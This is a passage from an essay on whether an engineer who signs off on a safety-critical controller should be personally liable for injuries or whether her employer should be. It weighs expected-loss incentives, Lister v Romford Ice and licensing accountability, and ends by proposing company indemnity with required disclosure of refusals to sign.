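There is also an economic argument against making Keller alone liable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault causes a €2 million injury, an expected loss of €20,000. A company that must pay in full has reason to spend up to €20,000 on removing the fault. If Keller alone were liable and owned €150,000, her expected loss would be at most 1% of that, or €1,500. If she considered only money, she would check far too little, and if the injury happened, most of the passenger's loss would go unpaid.

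In practice, liability already tends to fall on firms, even where the law holds individuals liable. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had run over his own father at work. The House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse his employer for the father's compensation, in a claim brought by the employer's insurer. British insurers then agreed not to bring such claims against employees except in cases of collusion or deliberate wrongdoing. Florida lets an engineering firm use its contract to protect its individual engineers from a client's negligence claims for purely financial loss, but not from claims for personal injury.

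Defenders of personal liability reply that an engineer with something to lose can refuse to sign. Suppose Keller suspects a fault, but checking would delay delivery and cost the company €40,000 in penalties. A manager who looked only at expected damages of €20,000 would ship the controller. Keller can answer that she won't risk her career on it, which is harder to argue with than a general worry about safety. If the firm bears every consequence, she no longer has that reason, and her refusal is only an opinion about how the firm should risk its money.

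This is a good argument for holding her personally accountable, but a weaker one for making her pay compensation. The threat to her licence already gives her a reason to refuse, whether she is rich or poor. It is also unclear whether more personal exposure would make her check better. British audits seem to have improved once partners had to sign them, but physicians diagnosed no better than a control group when Liu and Wu told them they were fully responsible.

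It makes more sense for the company to compensate the passenger and for Keller to answer to her licensing board for her own decision. The company should promise her in writing to cover any damages and legal costs, except for deliberate wrongdoing. That promise doesn't weaken her power to refuse, since no employer can restore a licence the board takes away. But that power does little good if the company can quietly pass the form to a more willing colleague, so the contract should require the company to tell both the operator and the assessor whenever an engineer declines to sign, and why.
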